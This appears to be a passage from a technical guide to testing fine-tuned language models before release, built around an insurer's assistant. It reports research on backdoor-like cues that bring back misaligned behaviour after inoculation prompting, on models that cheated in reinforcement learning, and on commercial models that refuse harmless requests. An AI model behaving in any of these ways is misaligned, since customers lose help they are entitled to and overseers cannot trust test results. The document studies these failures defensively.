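A developer who discovers bad behaviour may try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure code alone and trained them further on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, 0.41% of answers given with the coding system prompt were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. This result is much weaker than the one for mixed data. The test used eight questions, with 100 answers per question in each of three training runs, so 0.41% is only about ten answers, and most of them came from two questions. Further training removed nearly all of the misalignment in this case, but a test without the coding system prompt would have suggested that it had removed all of it.

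Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the bad behaviour from spreading. The developer adds a system prompt to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removes it when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will attribute the insecure code to the instruction, so that training does not change its behaviour in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude and reported 75% to 90% less emergent misalignment.

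The added prompt may become a cue. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in this way on five sets of harmful advice. On average, 1.2% of its answers were misaligned without a system prompt and 48.1% with the one from training. That prompt asks for malice outright, so nobody would use it with customers. More worryingly, harmless prompts can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described them as "a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model did not.

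A prompt can act as a cue even when it means the opposite of the training prompt. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary ones, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The questions for those 90 answers all asked for an unusual answer format. When asked for their name in that format with no system prompt, most of the models rarely or never said Hitler. With the training prompt they nearly always did, and they often did even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the models said Hitler 0% to 90% of the time, depending on the random seed.

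Inoculation explains only part of this. Models trained on the same data without an inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies, and in 69% with the cue "be funny". When a second inoculation prompt with different wording was used, only cues that closely resembled it still triggered the behavior. The effect therefore depends heavily on how the inoculation prompt is worded, and nobody yet seems able to predict how.

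*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to tie the bad behaviour to an invented token that no user would type. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, prompts that resembled the training prompts still raised misalignment, even without the token. The same prompts had made no difference before the fine-tuning.

Training on the model's own text seems to help some models. Dubiński and colleagues asked models to answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned each model on either its own wrong answers or another model's, using that request as the inoculation prompt. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight unrelated questions when the prompt included the request.

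| Fine-tuned model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

GPT-4.1 received a differently worded request, so only the other two rows are directly comparable. Including written reasoning in the training answers lowered DeepSeek's rate to 3.1%. Training on those answers with the reasoning deleted also lowered it, to 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the drop. Including the reasoning did not lower Qwen3-32B's rate.

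The fact that other people wrote the insurer's tickets is no reason to have the model rewrite them all. Without an inoculation prompt, training a model on text it had written itself did not reliably reduce misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on bad security advice gave misaligned answers to plain questions 56.3% of the time when another model had written the advice, and 76.8% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written it.

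*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that changes the training prompts instead. It starts with data in which most examples show a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together. The few clean examples, 5% of the data, are repeated until they fill a quarter of the training run. These get varied, neutral system prompts, and only the rest get the inoculation prompt. Under prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour, it appeared less often than after standard inoculation in all six set-ups, but on average more often than after training on clean data alone. The method depends on sorting the examples correctly, because bad examples mixed in with the clean ones brought the behaviour back.

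### SURF, a search for unknown cues

These researchers knew what was in their training data and could guess the cue. Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF that searches for failures without that knowledge. It needs only the ability to send prompts to the model:

1. **Describe the failure.** The tester writes a rubric that says which behaviour is wrong and when, for example contradicting a user who is right.
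2. **Collect attributes.** A language model describes a large set of prompts in short phrases, such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query restricts the response format". Murray and colleagues took theirs from the prompts in Tülu 3's training data.
3. **Generate prompts.** The program draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. One round typically produces 360 prompts.
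4. **Score the replies.** The tested model answers, and another model scores each reply from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
5. **Keep the worst.** A buffer holds the prompts with the highest scores so far, together with their attributes.
6. **Change the odds.** Attributes that occur in the buffer get more weight in the next round, and the program returns to step 3.

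The weight of attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores of all prompts in the buffer that have it:

$$w(a)=\sum_{j\in\text{buffer}} s_j\cdot \mathbf{1}[a\in A_j],$$

where $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$, $A_j$ is its set of attributes, and the last factor is 1 if $a$ is in that set and 0 if not. Dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of drawing $a$.

Suppose the buffer holds three prompts. The first uses formal words and a list of conditions, and it scored 90. The second uses formal words to ask about cooking, and it scored 80. The third asks about cooking without capital letters, and it scored 30. Each feature's weight is the sum of the scores of the prompts that contain it, so formal words get $90+80=170$, cooking 110, the list 90 and missing capitals 30. In the next round, the program draws formal words 42.5% of the time and missing capitals 7.5% of the time.

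A search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds. Because it may settle on a single kind of failure, Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel. They tested Tülu 3 and six commercial models from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 families for five misplaced behaviours, and examined 75 top-ranked prompts for each pairing of model and behaviour. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused harmless requests in 100% of these outputs, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 1%. The rate of wrongly contradicting the user ranged from 9% for Opus 4.5 to 85% for Tülu 3. Needless mathematics was rare in every model.

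These percentages are shares of the prompts the search produced, not of ordinary prompts. At 360 prompts a round, 15 searches of ten rounds each would try 54,000 prompts to find those 75. GPT-5.1 certainly did not refuse every harmless request. The figures are also not a reliable way to rank the models, because a low figure may only mean that the search went badly.

Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, made 20 reworded versions of each, and sampled 100 replies to every version. Apart from the searches for needless mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. The searches had therefore found regions of input where the model fails often, rather than isolated failures. A search cannot show how often customers' prompts fall in those regions.

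### TURF, from a failure back to the data

A second program, TURF, looks for the training examples behind a failure. It requires access to the training data. A language model first lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every training reply, and the program groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. Given a failure, it then works backwards:

1. A language model describes the bad reply without seeing the rubric. This keeps it from writing only that the reply broke the rule.
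2. Another model, which does have the rubric, picks the attributes most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples".
3. The program finds the 1,000 most similar reply attributes in the training data.
4. It counts which clusters of prompt attributes go with those replies.
5. Of the attributes that the failing prompt has, it reports the one whose cluster has the highest count.

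For Tülu 3's unwanted code, formal and elaborate vocabulary came out on top, with 831 hits out of 1,000.

The count doesn't adjust for how common an attribute is in the training data as a whole. If nearly all training prompts were in English, "the query is in English" would score close to 1,000 for almost any failure. The insurer would have this problem immediately, because all its tickets begin with the same kind of header. It should compare each count with the attribute's share of all the tickets, then check the suspected attribute by changing the data and retraining, as Murray and colleagues did with the inventions.

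### A matched-pair test for the insurer

The insurer can read its own training data, which gives it an advantage over someone testing a commercial model from outside. Murray and colleagues measured how strong a suspected cue was by adding it to plain prompts and counting how much more often the behaviour appeared. In one case they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for one-word answers. The rewritten questions did not ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder.

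A fine-tuner can turn this into a routine test. It begins with a list of surface features in the training set and what the replies do when each is present. Here is an invented list for the insurer's 20,000 tickets:

| Feature of the ticket | Share of tickets | Habit in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Header with ticket number and product | 100% | always tries to help, never refuses |
| "LEGACY" in the header | 6% | asks for original receipts by post |
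| Layout of the web form | 8% | one line, no details |
| Message all in capitals | 2% | apologises and offers money |

The "LEGACY" tickets came from a company the insurer had taken over, where staff asked nearly everyone for receipts that the policy does not require. A grader that compares replies with the archive would accept the same requests from the model, just as it would accept the wrong 72-hour deadline.

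Next, the insurer chooses 200 questions that have nothing to do with the feature, such as how to change a bank account or add a second driver. It puts each question to both models in matched versions that differ only in the header, and samples five replies to each version. One version has an invented header that occurs nowhere in the archive, to show how the models react to any unfamiliar line at the top. Suppose that these are the shares of replies that make a needless demand:

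| Header | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Invented header | 1% | 2% |
| Usual ticket header | 1% | 2% |
| Ticket header with "LEGACY" | 2% | 9% |

If $p$ is the failure rate of the candidate and $b$ that of the baseline, and $c(x)$ is question $x$ with the cue added, the effect of the cue is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p(c(x_i))-p(x_i)\big)-\big(b(c(x_i))-b(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

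For the "LEGACY" header this is $(9-1)-(2-1)=7$ percentage points. Subtracting the baseline's change removes the header's effect on a model that never trained on the tickets. The usual header and the invented one each account for 1 point, so most of the effect comes from the word "LEGACY".

The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of questions, because five replies to the same question tend to be similar. To get the standard error, the insurer can compute the expression in square brackets for each question and divide its standard deviation across questions by $\sqrt{n}$. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error is $25/\sqrt{200}\approx 1.8$ points, so an effect of 7 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. As with slices found automatically, the insurer should repeat any positive result with new questions.

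Pre-release testing should also cover variants of each cue, including ones that mean the opposite, such as "NOT LEGACY". The work on inoculation prompts suggests that these may also act as cues.

The ticket header, the first row of the feature list, needs a different set of questions. The insurer's ordinary test has tickets with headers, and its safety test has harmful requests without them. Neither test includes a harmful request with a header, although the header appears in 20,000 training examples in which the assistant always tries to help. If the website adds the header to every message, any harmful request sent through it will have one. Adding the header to the existing safety test takes little work and is probably the most valuable cue test the insurer can run.

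If a cue has an effect, the insurer can rewrite the replies in that batch or add tickets that have "LEGACY" in the header and good replies. Both kinds of change worked for Tülu 3. The insurer then has to retrain the model and run the test again.

### Objections to testing for cues

Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up a toy setting, and no sensible company would train a model on poisonous recipes, so it is fair to object that the failures they found are more severe than a company should expect. In Murray and colleagues' work, which used real data, the failures were mostly clumsy ones such as unwanted code, false corrections and needless refusals. Some were worse, such as a model treating a parent's plea about a child locked in a room as a riddle. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an intermediate case, an experiment at Anthropic in which models learned to cheat during realistic reinforcement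 learning. Later safety training removed the misaligned behaviour from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. For an insurer with ordinary tickets, the evidence supports expecting bad habits to reappear in unexpected contexts, but gives much less reason to expect malicious behaviour.

A failure can be worth testing for even if it affects only 1.4% of answers to questions that mention seafood, because the harm also depends on how often the cue occurs. If 5,000 of the insurer's million daily prompts had "LEGACY" in the header, a 7-point increase in the failure rate would mean 350 additional failures a day. A cue in the system prompt or the website's template is present in every conversation, and the highest rates for code came from a system prompt. System prompts can also reduce failures. When Murray and colleagues ran SURF on Claude models with Anthropic's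 published system prompts, it found far fewer failures, and those it found were harder to reproduce.

It is harder to answer the objection that the searches themselves can miss failures. SURF finds only failures that someone has described in a rubric, and only through attributes on its list. Murray and colleagues also limited it to single questions, without longer conversations. A hand-written list of features has similar gaps. Kwon and colleagues compared two ways of predicting which system prompts would bring back misaligned behaviour in inoculated models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect had a rank correlation of 0.67 with similarity in meaning to the training prompt, as measured by a separate program, and 0.89 with similarity between the model's own internal activations. When the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlations were −0.24 and 0.90. Someone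 who reads the prompts may therefore overlook strong cues.

If the insurer has the model's weights, it can use this result to extend its list. It can run several thousand varied prompts through the candidate, rank them by how closely their activations resemble those of the "LEGACY" tickets, and test the closest ones first. Kwon and colleagues showed this only for system prompts and two Qwen2.5 models, so low similarity doesn't prove that a prompt is safe. The method also needs a known batch for comparison, so a search like SURF works better for cues from the base model's earlier training, whose data the insurer will usually never see. The insurer should run that search with its own system prompt.

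## How sampling settings and system prompts change the result

The insurer tested the model at a temperature of 0 with the website's system prompt, but customers will get replies sampled at a temperature of 0.7, some of them through the broker portal. The same model can fail more or less often under these conditions than it did in the test.

### Temperature and top-p

If $z_i$ is the score, or logit, that the model computes for token $i$, the probability of that token at temperature $\tau$ is

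$$P_\tau(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. The formula would divide by zero at $\tau=0$, so programs treat that setting as greedy decoding.

When there are only two possible tokens and the odds of the bad one against the good one are $o$ at a temperature of 1, the formula gives odds of $o^{1/\tau}$ at temperature $\tau$. A bad token with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds are $(1/99)^2$, which gives a probability of about 0.01%. At 1.5, they are $(1/99)^{2/3}\approx 0.047$, which gives a probability of about 4.5%, more than 400 times the probability at 0.5.

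| Bad token at temperature 1 | At 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.14% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 0% | 16% | 23% | 36% |
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 64% | 57% |

The middle row shows the question about the burst pipe in an empty house, where the model gave the wrong answer "Yes" a probability of 30%. The insurer's test at temperature 0 would get "No" every time, but at 0.7 the assistant would tell 23% of customers with this question that they are covered. The last row shows that lowering the temperature makes the failure more common when the bad token is already the most likely.

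Top-p sampling removes improbable tokens before the draw. The program sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With a top-p of 0.95, the bad token in the first row can't appear at a temperature of 1, because the good token already has 99%. If the program applies the temperature before top-p, as is common, the good token still has 95.5% at a temperature of 1.5, so the bad token remains excluded. A small further increase, to just above 1.56, brings the good token below 95%, and the bad token then appears in about one reply in twenty.

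Whether top-p sampling removes the 1% token also depends on the threshold. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values for Claude, and 0.999 would keep the token even at a temperature of 1. The result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the other 99% were divided evenly among 200 acceptable words, the bad token would be the most probable, so top-p would keep it and greedy decoding would choose it every time.

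If the insurer has the token probabilities, it can calculate how a new temperature would affect the choice of a single token. It can't do this for a whole reply without generating new text, because a different early token changes everything after it. The insurer therefore has to test at 0.7 to learn the failure rate at that temperature.

### Refusals at different temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how far temperature and chance affect refusals. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random draws.) Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen counted a flip if the replies to one request did not all get the same label. These are the flip rates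 for five replies at one temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the requests that flipped did so only between refusing and answering in part. Across all 20 replies, 24.9% of requests got more than one label, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. The most unstable requests were mainly for copyrighted text, where it is less obvious that the model should refuse.

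A higher flip rate doesn't necessarily mean more failures. The share of replies that complied fully was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that the models wrote less coherent text at that setting and so failed to help with the request. Fraser and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on models they had fine-tuned on everyday instructions. By contrast, their Llama models fulfilled more harmful requests on average at the higher temperature, whichever dataset they had trained on, while temperature made no visible difference to the Mistral models. But the Llama ranges across five training seeds overlapped so much that a team with a single fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite.

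At temperature 0.7, Fraser and her coauthors also dropped any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. This cut-off would remove the 1% token in the example above, so their results provide little evidence about sampling without such a cut-off. The two studies together give no general rule for correcting a result from temperature 0.

Larsen also estimated how often a test with one reply per request gets the wrong label, though only for Llama and with a different grader. A single reply matched the most common label among the five replies at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. When Larsen pooled all 20 replies across the four temperatures, agreement was 92.5%, an error of about 7.5%. The true error is probably somewhat higher, because the single reply was also counted in determining the most common label.

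Scoring a test against the most common label is also lenient. If a model refuses a request four times and complies once, a one-reply test that gets a refusal counts as correct. Larsen recommends one reply per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but finding a failure that must almost never happen can take thousands of replies.

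### Why replies differ at temperature 0

The flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Larsen compared the replies and found that the text itself varied between seeds. Llama gave exactly the same reply with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

The grader's labels also varied. Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the grader still gave mixed labels for 9 of them (5.8%). The grader therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If it were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it could account for about 50 of the 81 flips. For Llama, it gave mixed labels to identical replies for only 1 of 643 requests. Larsen had left the grader at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency. Running it at temperature 0 would probably make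 such flips rarer.

The model's own variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 100.8, and this rounds to 101.

Servers process several customers' prompts together in a batch, and the program chooses the order of additions to suit the size of the batch. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason the same prompt can give different results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same batch gives the same result each time, even though a common explanation for the variation had been that a chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable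 order.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company changed the program so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were the same. Both birthplaces are correct, so replies with different text don't always get different verdicts in a test.

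A rounding error can change the reply only where two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the tokens a small Qwen2.5 model chose when it processed prompts singly and in batches of 32. Only 62 of 32,640 choices changed, and all 62 were among the 4.3% in which the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart. But a reply contains many choices, and one change can alter everything that follows. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of replies differed somewhere between the two conditions. Fine-tuning the model to prefer its first choice more strongly cut this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

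They also found that a model can pass a repeatability check under some conditions and still give different results under others. Changing the batch size made no numerical difference with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens it did in batches of 8 and 16, though not in batches of 32. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Qwen3-8B's reply to one prompt changed in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. With only one prompt, this shows only that such a change can happen. The number format also matters. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different greedy replies from the same model and hardware in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16.

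These differences can look alarming on a small test. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Calculating in a 32-bit format removed almost all of the variation.

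Rounding should have little effect on the insurer's average failure rate, because the replies are short and there are 2,000 test tickets. It matters more for a single important prompt. One correct greedy reply about the missing policyholder doesn't prove that the assistant will answer correctly when the server is busy. The insurer could avoid this variation by running a deterministic mode, which would also make failures easier to reproduce but would slow the assistant down. In one trial, Thinking Machines' version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for another serving program. If the insurer uses this mode only in its tests, the results will be repeatable but won't reflect the conditions its customers get.

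### Safety prompts in training and in use

A safety prompt is a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful without causing harm. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems, with a safety prompt in every example or without one. They gave each model 400 harmful requests, again with and without the safety prompt. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs.

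| | Used without safety prompt | Used with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuned without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Fine-tuned with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

The same safety prompt that made the original model safer, and the model trained without it, made the model trained with it more harmful. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Its size is the difference between the two effects:

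$$(18.08-6.83)-(1.08-11.00)=11.25+9.92=21.17\text{ percentage points}.$$

Averaging over the two fine-tuned models would hide the safety prompt's effect, since mean harmfulness is 8.9% without the prompt and 9.6% with it.

Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is used, a method they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". This lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems to 30.0%, from 33.5% when they used the safety prompt at both stages, but both scores were well above the original model's best of about 20%.

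The effect was smaller for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding the safety prompt at inference lowered the rate of harmful replies from 22.75% to 4.50% when the model had been fine-tuned without the prompt, but only from 36.25% to 27.00% when it had been fine-tuned with it. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on medical conversations, the rates were all below 4% and the method made little difference.

A plausible explanation is that the mathematics problems never call for a refusal, so the model learns to comply with any request in the format of its training data. The safety prompt would then act as a cue to comply, much as the coding system prompt brought out misaligned answers. Lyu and colleagues say they don't understand the mechanism well. They found that when a model was trained with one safety prompt, using a different one after training did not fully solve the problem.

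Adding 2,483 refusal examples to the training data reduced harmful replies to nearly zero on requests like those in the examples. It worked less well on 100 requests that began as a mathematics problem and ended by asking for something harmful. The model given the safety prompt during both training and use still gave harmful replies to 12% of these, compared with 4% for the model given the prompt only during use. Both percentages come from single runs.

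Only the safety text should differ between training and use, and the chat template's special tokens should be kept in both. When Lyu and colleagues left those tokens out of both, the rate of harmful replies was 40%, compared with 11% when they kept them.

The models in these experiments date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison is easy to repeat. The insurer can fine-tune one version with its system prompt and one without, then test each version with and without the prompt. The tests should include ordinary tickets as well as harmful requests, because a model that never saw the system prompt in training may follow the insurer's other instructions less well.

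### Testing combinations of settings

The comparison of safety prompts is a small factorial design, in which a tester tries every combination of the factors. Yuan and colleagues used a larger one, with two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes, or $2\times2\times3=12$ combinations. A test that changes one setting at a time from a fixed starting point can't reveal an interaction. If Lyu and colleagues had tested this way, starting with no safety prompt, they would have seen harmful replies fall from 11.00% to 6.83% when they added the prompt in training, and to 1.08% when they added it in use. They would have had no reason to expect that adding it in both would raise the rate to 18.08%.

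The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose that the insurer wants to test:

- four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1)
- three system prompts (website, broker portal and phone app)
- five templates for the customer's message, one for each channel
- two tool settings, with and without access to the customer's policy record
- three languages (English, Polish and German)

That makes $4\times3\times5\times2\times3=360$ combinations. A pairwise covering array is a smaller set of combinations in which every pair of settings appears at least once. Each combination contains only one pairing of a template with a temperature, and there are $5\times4=20$ such pairings, so the set needs at least 20 combinations.

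In this case 20 are enough. Each cell in the table below is one combination. W, B and A stand for the website, broker and app system prompts, En, Pl and De stand for English, Polish and German, and + and − mean tools are on or off.

| Template | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W En + | B De − | A Pl + | W En − |
| 2 | B Pl − | A En + | W De − | B Pl + |
| 3 | A De + | W Pl − | B En + | A De − |
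| 4 | W En − | B De + | A Pl − | W En + |
| 5 | B Pl + | A En − | W De + | B Pl − |

Any two settings from different factors, such as Polish and the website's system prompt, appear together in at least one cell. But no cell combines the broker portal's system prompt, English and tools switched off. If the assistant fails only with this combination, the test will miss the failure, even if half of the brokers use it. There are 367 ways to choose three settings from different factors, and each cell covers 10 of them, so 20 cells can cover at most 200. Covering all 367 would take at least 60 cells.

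Pairwise designs come from software testing, where a faulty pair of settings often crashes the program every time, but a language model may fail in only some of its replies. If a pair of settings caused a failure in 5% of replies and the insurer sampled 30 replies for the only cell with that pair, it would see no failure 21% of the time. If it did see failures, it would not know which of the cell's ten pairs caused them and would have to rerun the cell, changing one setting at a time.

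A full factorial design doesn't always need more replies. Running ten test prompts in each of the 360 combinations takes 3,600 replies, fewer than the 4,000 the insurer would need for 200 in each cell of the table. The estimate for any one combination would be very rough, but each temperature would have 900 replies and each pairing of a temperature with a system prompt would have 300. A pairwise design saves work mainly when each new combination is hard to set up, for example because it needs its own server.

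If a program can change all the settings with every request, it is simpler to draw a random combination for each test prompt. Among 4,000 prompts, about 222 would use the broker's system prompt, English and no tools. The insurer still needs separate tests of its most common combinations, because neither design reflects how often customers use each one. It should also drop any setting it won't use. For example, if it commits to a temperature of 0.7, only 90 combinations remain.

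### Faults in the serving software and the system prompt

Some failures come from the software that runs the model. Anthropic later explained that three such faults made Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some customers got far more bad replies than average. Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply.

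The last fault was in the step that picks the most probable tokens. The program used an approximate method to save time, and this sometimes dropped the most probable token. The error occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could also depend on which operations ran before or after, or on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. An earlier workaround had hidden the problem until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause.

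Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed tests to distinguish working from broken versions of the serving software, and planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

A system prompt can cause similar trouble. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation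 showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after its release. Anthropic doesn't give the evaluation's size, and one low score among many could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. The company also says that the line reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so a test of the line alone might have missed the problem.

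The same post describes a fault that a pairwise test could easily have missed. Anthropic meant to delete a session's older reasoning once if the user had been away for more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The fault arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's extended reasoning, and it affected only sessions that had been idle. It passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

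A change can turn out badly even when the developer has tested it and understands its effects. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, which seemed a reasonable tradeoff. Users disagreed with that tradeoff, and the company reversed the change a month later.

These accounts show that a release test should run on the same serving software, hardware and system prompt that customers will use, and should be repeated if any of these changes, even if the weights stay the same. The accounts all come from one company describing its own faults, so we can't tell from them how common such problems are elsewhere.

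The insurer can also send a few hundred fixed prompts with fixed replies through the test and production servers and compare the probabilities each gives to the same tokens. This check is more sensitive than comparing scores. Rounding will cause small differences, but if the token "No" has a probability of 99% on one server and 80% on the other, something is wrong, even though greedy decoding gives the same answer on both.

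## How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose the insurer tests its assistant on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use, with the live settings and servers, and no reply fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the test only limits how high it could plausibly be.

### What a clean test allows

If each reply fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ replies are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

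$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial experienced it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns that observing no cases doesn't show that a treatment never causes the side effect.

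For the insurer, 1,000 clean replies give a bound of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean replies. If the failure is a leaked medical file, the insurer may want more than 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The bound rises with each failure in the test:

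| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | With 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 0.30% |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 0.47% |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 0.63% |
| 3 | $7.8/n$ | 0.78% |

By the same reasoning, the 8 failures among the insurer's 2,000 archived tickets (0.4%) are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.72% on such tickets.

The formula also gives the chance that a test catches a failure at all. Among $n$ replies, at least one fails with probability

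$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

When $p=1/n$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ prompts is about $1-1/e$, or 63%. A one-in-a-million failure therefore has a 63% chance of appearing in a day of a million prompts, and a 99.9% chance over a week at that rate. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the chance is 0.1%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. At $10^{-9}$, a tester would need three billion replies for a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

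### Rare prompts and rare replies

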